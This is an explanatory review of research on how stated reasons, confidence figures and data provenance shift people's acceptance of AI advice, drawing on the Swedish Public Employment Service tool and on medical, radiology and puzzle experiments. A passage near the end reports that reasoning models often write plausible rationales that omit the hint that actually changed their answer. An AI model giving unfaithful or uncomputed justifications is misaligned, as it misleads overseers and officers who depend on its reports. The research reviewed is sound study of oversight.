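# How explanations, confidence figures and data provenance change reliance on AI advice, and when they widen gaps between demographic groups

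## What does the officer see, and what counts as relying on it well?

Public agencies increasingly give AI-generated proposed answers or risk scores to people who decide individual cases, such as employment counsellors, child protection workers and police officers. These people usually still make the final decision. Researchers study whether people follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They also study what changes when the advice comes with a reason, a confidence figure or a note on the data, and whether the remaining mistakes fall more heavily on one demographic group than on another.

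The Swedish Public Employment Service has run one of the better documented systems. From 2020 its caseworkers used a statistical tool to help decide whether a jobseeker should search for work alone, get a coach from a private provider under the Prepare and Match programme, or move on to more intensive help. A neural network estimated the person's chance of finding a job within six months, and the tool turned that estimate into one of three recommendations using cut-offs that depended on the length of unemployment. Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024) report in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* that caseworkers saw the recommendation and a ranked list of the ten factors that mattered most. They did not see the estimated chance or any figure for how often the tool was right.

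In an example from Berman and colleagues, two people have been out of work for a long time, and the network puts one's chance of a job at 5% and the other's at 45%. Both are labelled "too far away from the job market", although the second is just below the cut-off for getting a coach. A caseworker who disagrees with the recommendation has much better grounds for overriding it in the second case, but the two cases look alike on the screen. Overriding also took effort. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, analysed 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made with this tool in 2022, and reports that caseworkers needed a committee's approval to give someone a coach against the recommendation and had to record a reason for withholding a recommended coach.

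### Frontline officers, and the people who stand in for them in experiments

A caseworker of this kind is a frontline officer, someone who decides individual cases for a public service. Scholars of public administration use the term "street-level bureaucrat", which the political scientist Michael Lipsky used in 1980 for public workers who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over how they do it. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's page on the expanded thirtieth anniversary edition of *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky's examples included police officers, social workers, unemployment counsellors and some health workers.

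Software can narrow that discretion even when the officer still formally makes the decision. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's public register of AI systems, describes a tool that highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications under the Temporary Foreign Worker Program. More of the officer's work is now verifying what the software picked out, and less of it is interpreting the file.

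Most experiments on AI advice do not test such people. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Lay people or crowd workers took part in 20 of the 22, and seven of the 22 used a simulated AI system.

This evidence is still worth using for a practical reason. Researchers can tell whether someone wrongly followed advice only if they know the right answer, and in a public office that answer often comes late or never. Once a caseworker has sent a jobseeker to a programme, nobody can observe whether that person would have found work without it. In an experiment, the researcher chooses cases with known answers, plants errors in the advice and assigns the displays at random, so a difference in behaviour can only come from the display. Doctors fall somewhere in between. Like caseworkers, they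 are trained and answer for what happens to individual people, but later tests often settle whether a diagnosis was right.

How much of this applies to a job centre is less certain. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 online participants to imagine that they worked in a university's student support office and to predict, with AI advice, which students would drop out. Participants received £3, and no student's support depended on their answers. Spillner and colleagues acknowledge that the imagined stakes may have lowered engagement. Real caseworkers also have guidelines and supervisors. In Sweden, the guidelines told caseworkers to follow the tool in most cases, which raises acceptance whatever the screen shows. An experiment on volunteers is therefore decent evidence that a display can shift behaviour in a certain direction, but weak evidence of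 how much it would shift the behaviour of working officers.

### Reasons, confidence figures and data provenance

A cue is anything that appears with a recommendation to help a person judge it.

One kind of cue is a rationale, a stated reason for the recommendation, such as text, a list of influential features, a highlighted image or a set of similar past cases. The Swedish list of ten factors is a rationale, though a thin one. *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a linguistic analysis of the agency's letters to jobseekers, points out that the letters listed factors such as unemployment duration and city of residence without indicating the direction of each one's effect. A 45-year-old cannot tell from such a list whether age counted for or against a place. Caseworkers saw a similar list and had similar trouble. One told evaluators that "sometimes one cannot really understand what tilts the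 scale". The ranking was also approximate, because the agency produced it with LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction of a complex one and can yield different lists for the same prediction. In the letters, unemployment duration always came first, whatever its weight in the case.

A confidence figure is the system's stated probability that its recommendation for this case is right. Its usefulness depends on calibration, which means that about 80% of the recommendations marked 80% are right. A confidence figure is easy to confuse with a risk score, which predicts something about the person. A jobseeker with a 5% chance of finding work has a very low score, but the resulting recommendation may be very likely to be right. The Swedish score would have made a poor confidence figure even if caseworkers had seen it. Rambjer notes that it was the sum of the predicted probabilities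 of full-time and part-time work, and that nobody should read the sum as a probability.

Data provenance is information about the sources behind a recommendation, which may be case records, cited documents or the model's training data. The Swedish network learned from 1.1 million jobseeker profiles that the agency had collected over ten years, and the agency's website listed the 26 types of information used in each assessment. The quality of this information was harder to see. According to Rambjer, the agency could not verify what jobseekers entered about themselves, and the model relied heavily on averages for the postal area because it lacked individual data. When the agency checked case files by hand, 20–25% of them recorded a job or course of study that was missing from the outcome registers. A caseworker who knew this would have had reason to give less weight to the recommendation for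 a jobseeker whose circumstances differed from their neighbours'.

A recommendation or cue is opaque when the officer cannot check its basis or how reliable it is for the group in question. The Swedish display was opaque in both ways. In the agency's tests, the tool was 68% accurate overall, but 81% accurate for jobseekers with disabilities and 56% for young people. Berman and colleagues found that caseworkers saw none of these figures. Adding text does not by itself solve this, because an officer who cannot check a fluent paragraph is no better off than one who sees only a score.

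### Over-reliance, under-reliance and how to count them

Reliance here means behaviour, specifically whether a person accepts or overrides a recommendation. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance is accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Trust, by contrast, is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, the correlation between participants' reported trust and how often they agreed with the AI was only 0.25.

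Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it, is one of several causes of over-reliance. An officer may also accept wrong advice because the file holds no evidence against it, or because a rule makes overriding it tedious.

Some researchers count over-reliance more strictly. Much of the field uses what *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. If the judge answers before seeing the advice, researchers can see who changed their mind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts over-reliance only where a person's first answer was right, the advice was wrong and the person switched. Where the first answer already matches the advice, researchers cannot tell whether the person relied on the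 advice.

That point about causes is fair, but the broader definition suits public services better because caseworkers there commonly see the recommendation from the start, so there is no initial answer to compare with the final one. Asking for an initial answer can also change the behaviour being studied. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants accepted more wrong advice when they had to commit to an answer first.

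A short formula ties reliance to the accuracy of the final decisions. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, the share of its recommendations that are right. Let *c* be the share of final decisions that are right when the AI is right, and *r* the share that are right when the AI is wrong. Then

final accuracy = *a*·*c* + (1 − *a*)·*r*

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) express the same sum as correct acceptances plus correct overrides, using different symbols. For a yes-or-no decision, 1 − *c* is the rate of under-reliance and 1 − *r* is the rate of over-reliance. When there are three possible answers, as in the Swedish tool, an officer can reject a wrong recommendation and still choose another wrong answer. In that case, 1 − *r* overstates over-reliance.

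Suppose an AI system is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, so *a* = 0.8. In this invented example, officers with a plain display decide correctly in 90% of the cases where the AI is right and 50% of the cases where it is wrong. When the screen shows a persuasive reason, those shares become 98% and 25%.

| | Plain display | Persuasive reason |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 72 | 78.4 |
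| Right advice rejected (of 80) | 8 | 1.6 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 10 | 15 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 82 | 83.4 |

On average accuracy alone, the persuasive reason is better by a little over one case in a hundred. But it also raises the number of AI errors that officers accept from 10 to 15, so they catch a quarter of them instead of half.

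Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm each error does. If every wrong decision does equal harm, the persuasive reason is the better display. But agencies commonly justify keeping a person in the process as a safeguard against the model's errors, and the persuasive reason makes that safeguard half as effective. The errors that officers now miss are also more likely to form a pattern, because a model that is wrong about one type of household gives every officer the same wrong advice, whereas officers who misjudge a case on their own may well err in different directions.

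The result also depends on *a*. If *c* and *r* in each column stay the same, the two displays lead to equally many right decisions when the AI is right about 76% of the time. At 70%, the plain display leads to 78 right decisions and the persuasive one to 76. An agency could therefore find that a display helps with one system and harms with a slightly worse one, even though its officers behave the same way with both.

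A second sum, *c* + *r*, shows whether people can tell good advice from bad. Someone who cannot will accept the same share of both, which makes the sum 1. If that share is 70%, for instance, *c* is 0.7 and *r* is 0.3. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that such a person's expected accuracy never exceeds the AI's own. In the example, *c* + *r* is 1.40 with the plain display and 1.23 with the persuasive reason, so the officers became worse at telling good advice from bad even though their average score went up.

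Schoeffer and colleagues construct a starker case, in which two displays each raise final accuracy from 50% to 60% with an AI system that is right 70% of the time. Under the first display, people accept only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. Under the second, they accept 90%, including every wrong one, and the 10% they override are all correct recommendations. In the formula, *r* is 1 under the first display and 0 under the second.

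Final accuracy can obscure reliance errors in real data too. The simulated AI system that Spillner and colleagues used was right in 11 of 15 cases, or 73%. Participants' final accuracy was also 73%, even though they accepted only 73% of the suggestions. These figures imply that participants accepted about 82% of the right advice (*c* ≈ 0.82) and rejected about half of the wrong advice (*r* ≈ 0.5). The errors they avoided by rejecting wrong advice offset the errors they made by rejecting right advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance.

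### Which gap, and between whom

A subgroup gap is the difference between two demographic groups in how accurate, or how favourable, the decisions about them are. A gap in one can exist without a gap in the other. For example, an agency might investigate 20 of every 100 families in each of two groups, with 16 of the investigations warranted in the first group but only eight in the second. The groups would face the same rate of unfavourable decisions, but the decisions to investigate would be right half as often in the second.

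Which group the Swedish tool served better depends on the measure. Its accuracy was 81% for jobseekers with disabilities and 56% for young people, but the random baseline that the agency used for comparison scored 80% for jobseekers with disabilities and 44% for young people. The tool therefore improved on chance by one percentage point for people with disabilities and 12 points for young people. The baseline was high for jobseekers with disabilities because most of them in the agency's data were still out of work after six months, which made their outcomes easy to guess.

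The tool's accuracy was 73% for jobseekers born abroad and 61% for those born in Sweden. However, Berman and colleagues estimate that, among people who found work within six months, the tool had classified about 48% of the foreign-born and about 20% of the Swedish-born as needing support. If support is a benefit, the foreign-born did better on both measures. But support also carries a risk, since a jobseeker who turns down a place in Prepare and Match may lose unemployment compensation. Any claim about favourable outcomes therefore needs a definition of "favourable".

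Rambjer's study shows what caseworkers did with these recommendations. The tool recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their group's prospects of finding work would justify. Caseworkers countered this by placing more natives, which narrowed the gap in who got a place. Employment among natives then fell, and employment among immigrants did not change.

All of these gaps are between groups of people whom officers make decisions about. Officers belong to groups too, and new recruits may well over-rely on advice more than veterans, or men more than women. Such a difference counts as a subgroup gap here only if it affects the public unevenly, either because officers treat the same advice differently depending on whom it concerns or because some officers handle more of one group's cases. At the central offices Rambjer studied, jobseekers booked a time slot and the system assigned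 them a caseworker, which spread individual caseworkers' habits fairly evenly across jobseekers. Jobseekers who needed a translator went to a local office, where this was not the case.

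## Do stated reasons help people to reject wrong advice?

In the invented example of the persuasive reason, officers accepted more right advice and more wrong advice. Most real experiments that measured the two separately had similar results, although reasons did help people catch errors in a test of verbal logic. The participants in these experiments were students, online volunteers, radiologists and people who screen entries for an innovation challenge, not frontline officers.

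### What a reader can check in each kind of rationale

A list of influential features shows which facts most affected a prediction. A caseworker can compare the list with the file and notice, for instance, that the system used an old address. If the list also shows how much each fact raised or lowered the prediction, the caseworker can question whether a fact should have so much influence. But the list includes only facts the model used, so it won't show missing information, such as a job offer that arrived yesterday.

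Image highlights colour the parts of a picture that affected the answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, made theirs by covering one small square of the picture at a time and recording the size, but not the direction, of the change in the model's score for its chosen answer. A bright patch could therefore have counted for the answer or against it. Readers can see from such a map that the model relied on an irrelevant corner of the picture, but it is harder for them to see that the model used the right part and interpreted it wrongly.

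An AI system can also support its advice with similar past cases, and the reader can judge whether they resemble the current one. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared reasons based on examples with reasons that stated a general rule, using a simulated AI system that judged the fat content of food from photographs. Participants' ratings of trust and preference poorly predicted how well they made decisions. The larger recent experiments have mostly tested written reasons instead.

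Stated reasons now usually come from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 68-year-old man who once had a heart attack. The AI system favoured atorvastatin, which mainly lowers cholesterol, over fenofibrate, which mainly lowers other blood fats called triglycerides. It cited a cholesterol reading of 2.9 against a target below 1.8, and a triglyceride reading of 5.9 against a recommended level below 1.7. A reader can check the readings in the case notes and the targets in a guideline. But deciding which problem to treat first, which is what the reader wanted advice on, takes medical judgement.

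### What happened when the advice was right and when it was wrong

The clearest evidence of harm comes from the same experiment. Khanna and colleagues gave 257 clinical-year medical students at a teaching hospital in China 15 prescription questions, each with five possible drugs. The students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and divided the points again. A random draw decided whether a student saw the recommendation alone or with a written reason. GPT-4o was right on 73% of the questions.

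When the advice was right, students who saw a reason put an average of 93.7% on the right drug, compared with 87.4% for students who did not. When the advice was wrong, students who saw a reason put less on the right drug, an average of 9.4% compared with 14.3%. Because right advice was much more common, reasons raised the overall average by 3.3 points. On these figures, reasons would raise the average for any system that is right more than about 44% of the time.

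Adding a reason to wrong advice mainly harmed students whose initial answer had been right. These students had all started out rating the right drug the most likely option. After wrong advice, they gave it a likelihood of only 21.3% when the advice included a reason and 35.7% when it didn't. Because the rating was low even without a reason, the recommendation alone probably caused much of the harm.

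Half the students saw the AI's top two drugs with percentages, such as 70% and 30%, and the other half saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that percentages made reasons more harmful, because attaching a reason to wrong advice lowered the share students put on the right drug by 6.6 points with percentages and 3.1 points with a single recommendation. This is less alarming than it sounds, because among students who received wrong advice with a reason, those who saw percentages still put more on the right drug (11.6%) than those who saw a single recommendation (7.3%). The drop was larger with percentages because students who received wrong advice without a reason did better when they saw percentages.

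Cohen and colleagues found that the effect of a reason can differ greatly between tasks. They first used visual puzzles in which students choose the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. In one experiment, 27 master's students answered each puzzle on their own, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing a reason, given as text or a heatmap. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the reason. Average confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the reason. The reason therefore made students more confident without making them more accurate, although an experiment with 27 students could easily miss a modest effect.

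In a larger experiment with the same kind of puzzle, 100 students worked in five groups of 20, one of them without AI. For each of the other four groups, the researchers picked ten puzzles, six that the AI got right and four that it got wrong. When the AI was wrong, students who saw a written reason found the right answer 16.2% of the time (about 13 of 80 attempts), and students who saw the AI's probability for each option found it 37.5% of the time (30 of 80). The differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). Some of the gap may be due to the puzzles, which the researchers chose separately for each group, and the written reasons and probabilities came from different AI systems. The figures are also an inexact measure of over-reliance, because each puzzle had eight options and a student could reject the AI's wrong answer but choose another wrong one.

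The result reversed when Cohen and colleagues gave 80 other students logic questions from the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, again six right and four wrong. Students who saw only its answer were correct 62.5% of the time when it was right and 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. With ChatGPT-5's written reasons, those figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Overall accuracy was 48.5% without the reasons and 72.5% with them, and the students who saw the reasons were the only group to beat the AI's 60%.

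This is the best evidence that reasons can help people catch errors, but it comes from two groups of 20 students. Pairwise tests support the gain in overall accuracy. The result for wrong advice alone is less secure because the paper reports the same test statistic for both, which looks like a copying error. Even with reasons, students corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 practising American radiologists, with an average of almost 14 years' medical experience, to diagnose 20 published cases each. One group worked without AI. The other three groups saw advice from GPT-4 as a short answer with little or no reasoning, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or a step-by-step argument. The step-by-step group was the most accurate,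 12.2 percentage points above the unaided group and 7.2 points above the short-answer group.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons helped radiologists to identify and correct the AI's errors, but their figures for wrong advice do not support this. Radiologists followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasons. With the short answer they followed 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the few words around the diagnosis were correct. Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasons came from more accurate advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the AI was right. It disappeared when the researchers kept only cases in which the AI was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, though this also removed many of the cases where the advice could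 have made a difference.

When the advice was wrong, radiologists did worst with the ranked list, giving its incorrect top diagnosis between 63% and 80% of the time. GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and in three of those the right diagnosis appeared lower on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop considering anything else. That may be part of the reason, but it does not explain why they stayed with the top entry when the right diagnosis was also on the list.

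Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 online participants in Germany and Austria whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Participants received advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Everyone saw an overall recommendation. Some also saw a written reason, some saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, and some saw both.

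Written reasons raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could be chance. The separate verdicts increased acceptance of correct advice by a similar amount, but they reduced rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Participants accepted more advice when the two verdicts agreed, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right. When the verdicts disagreed, participants behaved much as they did without them.

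Participants accepted right advice more often with the fullest display than with the plainest one (77.4% vs. 67.8%), but they rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% vs. 43.8%). The sum of these two rates, *c* + *r*, was almost unchanged (1.13 vs. 1.12), because participants simply agreed with the AI more often. This raised their accuracy from 61.8% to 66.9% because the AI was better at the task than they were.

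The experiments counted different things, so the changes within each row below matter more than the differences between rows.

| Experiment | What the figures count | Right advice, without → with a fuller reason | Wrong advice, without → with a fuller reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and colleagues, prescriptions | Average probability on the right drug | 87.4% → 93.7% | 14.3% → 9.4% |
| Cohen and colleagues, visual puzzles (27 students) | Correct answers | 64.8% → 62.0% | 33.7% → 33.7% |
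| Cohen and colleagues, verbal logic | Correct answers | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, short answer → step-by-step | Right diagnoses followed, wrong ones rejected | 81–90% → 91–94% | 69–75% → 70% |
| Mishra and colleagues, used cars | Correct decisions | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that comes closer to the screening work of a public agency. In it, 228 people screened 48 submissions to a global health challenge run by MIT Solve, an innovation programme. Of these screeners, 72 were experts and 156 were non-experts from the community, according to a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written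 rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, adding the rationale made screeners more likely to follow the recommendation but did not improve their decisions.

In the 2025 abstract, both AI groups outperformed unaided screeners. In a newer version of the research, quoted at length in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. This was partly because screeners who saw rationales rejected more submissions that an expert panel would have advanced. In both versions, adding a rationale increased compliance without improving decisions. Lane and colleagues also report tentative evidence that rationales led to more rejections of promising but unconventional ideas. If something similar happens in casework, people with unusual circumstances will lose out, but this experiment did not compare demographic groups.

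### Persuasion

Khanna and colleagues explain their results by persuasion. They argue that a language model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, while readers treat a good reason as a sign of a good answer. Their model starts from how a perfect reasoner would use the advice. Let *p* be the probability that a student gives the recommended drug before seeing the advice, *μ* the AI's accuracy and *n* the number of options. If the AI's errors fall evenly across the other options, the probability afterwards should be

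*pμ* / [*pμ* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *μ*)/(*n* − 1)]

A persuasive reason multiplies *pμ* by a number greater than one in both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose there are five drugs, the advice is 73% accurate, and a student initially thinks the recommended drug has a 20% chance of being right. Without a reason, the student should raise that estimate to 73%. If a reason doubles the weight of the advice, the estimate rises to 84%. The calculation is the same whether or not the recommended drug is right, so a reason that helps students accept good advice also makes them more likely to accept bad advice.

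Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate the AI would have to be to justify the students' answers. When the advice came with reasons, students reacted to right advice as if the AI were 88% accurate and to wrong advice as if it were 79% accurate. Without reasons, the figures were 84% and 76%. The AI was 73% accurate, so students overrated it in both conditions, and by three or four percentage points more when they saw reasons.

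The model's weak point is its assumption that reasons for wrong answers are, on average, as convincing as reasons for right ones. A language model might need a strained argument to defend a wrong answer, and an attentive reader might notice. Something like this could have happened with the law school questions, where reasons helped with both right and wrong advice.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) varied how persuasive the AI's reasons were. The 320 online participants predicted from short profiles either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. They saw GPT-4o's prediction either on its own or with a reason that the researchers had asked the model to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. Only the neutral reasons raised acceptance significantly above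 the level for predictions shown without reasons, and acceptance tapered off with the most extreme text. This suggests that persuasive wording was not responsible for over-reliance.

Accuracy was about the same in all the groups, and an exploratory analysis suggests this was because much of the additional acceptance was of wrong predictions. The experiment is good evidence that salesmanship doesn't drive over-reliance. It is weaker evidence on whether fluency does, because the neutral reasons were fluent too, and the extreme ones contained exaggerated and manipulative language that may have put readers off.

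### Effort

Another explanation is that people skip checking when they expect the effort to outweigh the benefit. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They had participants solve mazes with a simulated AI system, and varied how hard the maze was, how hard the AI's reasons were to use and how much a correct answer paid. All three affected over-reliance, and in some conditions giving reasons reduced it.

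The idea fits in one line. Checking is worthwhile when

(1 − *a*) · *d* · *L* > *k*

where *a* is the AI's accuracy, *d* the chance that a check catches an error, *L* the loss from an error that gets through and *k* the effort of checking. A reason helps if it makes checking easier or more effective. It does harm if it makes the AI seem more accurate than it is, because the reader then sees less point in checking. Better AI also weakens the incentive. If accuracy rises from 75% to 95%, the left-hand side falls to a fifth of its former value. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on the same problem for employers, who may have to spend more to motivate oversight as AI failures become rarer.

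Written reasons could have helped so little with the visual puzzles because checking them takes effort. A student has to translate the sentences back into shapes and positions first, whereas a reason about a verbal argument is already in words. But the reasons still did harm when Khanna and colleagues paid students for accuracy, with an average payment for an hour-long session of about five times the local hourly minimum wage. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, participants took longer to answer after reading extremely persuasive reasons but made no better decisions, so some people evidently do think about the reason and still cannot tell whether it is sound.

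A stated reason may also both encourage and discourage checking. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) studied 200 online participants who classified prices with AI advice, some of whom also saw a list of influential features. The lists made the system seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. But perceived transparency also went with more trust in the system's competence and a tendency to hold the system responsible for the outcome, and both were associated with more such switches. The researchers randomised the lists but not the trust or the sense of responsibility, so this division into helpful and harmful effects is only suggestive. If it holds, it would matter a good deal in public offices, where officers who hold the system responsible for a decision have less reason to look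 for its mistakes.

### Checkability

*In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2023) argues that a reason helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. A route drawn through a maze does this, because anyone can follow it and see whether it reaches the exit. But if an AI predicts whether a jobseeker will find work, a ranked list of the features it used does not let a person verify the prediction.

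This account fits the law school questions well, because everything needed to answer them is in the text and students can check each step of a reason against it. The prompt also asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on every option, which would have let students compare the case for the recommended answer with what the AI wrote about the others. However, the reasons based on a commercial preparation guide were also verbal, and students who saw them corrected only 36.2% of the AI's errors. Cohen and colleagues changed the task, the AI model and the style of the reasons at once between the visual and verbal experiments, so it is unclear from their results whether being able to check the reasons made the difference.

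The radiologists' results are harder to explain with Fok and Weld's account. The radiologists had the scan in front of them and the training to test each step of the argument, but they followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the argument as without it. Being able to check a reason does not seem to be enough, because the reader also has to check it and be able to recognise the flaw.

Checkability best explains where reasons help, and some form of persuasion best explains why acceptance rises elsewhere. Effort helps to explain why people ignore reasons that they could have checked. Frontline officers' systems commonly predict future events, such as whether someone will find a job within six months. On the day of the decision, an officer can check the facts that a reason cites but not the prediction itself. Written rationales would therefore probably improve error detection less in a job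 centre than they did with the law school questions, though only an experiment with caseworkers could settle this.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

A recommendation can be right even when the facts in its stated reasons are wrong. *Did AI Get It Right?*, MIT Solve's review of its own screening tool, reports that when the AI and human reviewers both rejected a submission, the humans thought at least one of the AI's reasons was incorrect 53% of the time. An officer who overrode every recommendation that came with a faulty reason would reject a lot of good advice. The radiologists did not do this. With the step-by-step format, they followed 94.0% of correct diagnoses when the explanation contained an error, compared with 90.8% when the explanation was correct. They may have recognised the diagnosis independently, or they may not have read the explanation closely.

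A rationale is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer, and it can be accurate about the case without being faithful. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to questions and examining cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also wrote the reasons for the visual puzzles in the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. In most of these cases, a reader would have seen a plausible argument that left out the hint that had changed the answer.

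Displays that seem to show how a system works can have the same problem. Mishra and colleagues queried GPT-5.1 about the used cars three times independently, once with the photographs, once with the technical details and once with everything. The first two verdicts appeared beside the overall recommendation and looked like the basis for it, but the model had not used them to produce it. Their agreement with the recommendation therefore amounted to a second and third opinion from the same model and did not show how it had reached its answer.

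An individual decision may be right even if the stated reason does not reflect how the system reached its recommendation, as long as the argument is sound and the officer can check it. Faithfulness matters much more when the question is whether the system treats groups differently. A rationale that never mentions nationality is poor evidence that nationality played no part. An officer cannot test this by reading the rationale. The agency would have to change the nationality in the input, along with details that reveal it, such as place of birth, and see whether the recommendation changes.

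## Does a confidence figure help people to know when to trust the advice?

A written reason tends to make people accept more of an AI system's advice, whether it is right or wrong. A confidence figure has the narrower purpose of showing people which recommendations to doubt. Cohen and colleagues found hints, using visual puzzles, that probabilities can do this better than written reasons. Other experiments have found that people respond to such figures, but better decisions are harder to get, because the figures have to be accurate and people have to be better than the AI at some cases and know which ones.

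### Where the figure comes from

An AI system that sorts cases into categories usually computes a probability for each category and recommends the most probable one. The probability of the recommended category can serve as the confidence figure. If a model estimates that one jobseeker has a 5% chance of finding work and another has a 45% chance, it predicts "no job" for both, with 95% confidence for the first and 55% for the second.

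The confidence figure can be wrong because training pushes a model to put ever more probability on the right answers to examples it has already seen, which can make its confidence too high on new ones. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people who answer questions together with AI, notes that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated and that their high-confidence predictions are often wrong.

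Some scores that look like percentages are not probabilities. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, analysed a loan experiment whose confidence score was a measure of the model's uncertainty rescaled to 0–100. Scores below 44.3 counted as low. When there are only two possible answers, the model's answer must have a probability of at least 50%, so a score of 40 can't be its chance of being right.

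A language model can also state its confidence as a number or a phrase. It produces "90% sure" the same way it produces the rest of its text, and the number may not be based on any calculation of its error rate.

### Calibration and the rule for using it

Calibration can only be judged over many cases. In this invented example, a system makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and gives half of them a confidence figure of 60% and the other half 80%.

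| Figure shown | Recommendations | Right if calibrated | Right if overconfident | Right if underconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 25 | 35 |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 35 | 45 |

Researchers often summarise such a table as the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of cases at each level. Here it is zero for the calibrated system and ten percentage points for the other two. One wrong recommendation marked 80% does not show that a system is miscalibrated, since even the calibrated system gets ten of its 50 recommendations at that level wrong. A system that is calibrated on average can still be overconfident about one demographic group.

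A calibrated confidence figure may still not help people to know when to trust the advice. If a system is right 70% of the time and marks every recommendation 70%, it is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use the figure to pick out the errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses the term metacognitive sensitivity for how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Its mathematical analysis shows that people can do better with a less accurate AI system if its metacognitive sensitivity is higher.

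The ideal way to use the figure, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, describe it, is to take the AI's answer when its chance of being right on the case is higher than one's own, and otherwise to keep one's own answer. Let *q* be the AI's chance of being right and *h* the officer's. If there are two possible answers, the errors are independent and the two disagree, the AI is right with probability

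*q*(1 − *h*) / [*q*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *q*)]

This probability is above one half exactly when *q* is larger than *h*. For an officer who is right 70% of the time and receives a contrary recommendation marked 80% confident, it is 63%.

Applying the rule requires both *h* and *q*. Suppose officers use the calibrated system from the table, and each officer, like the AI, is right in 70% of cases overall.

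| The officer | 50 cases marked 60% | 50 cases marked 80% | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows their accuracy is 70% | Own answer, 35 right | AI's answer, 40 right | 75 |
| Believes it is 85% | Own answer, 35 right | Own answer, 35 right | 70 |
| Believes it is 55% | AI's answer, 30 right | AI's answer, 40 right | 70 |
| Finds the same cases hard as the AI does | Either answer, 30 right | Either answer, 40 right | 70 |

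People who misjudge their own accuracy by 15 points in either direction lose the whole benefit of a confidence figure. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 people, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have accepted.

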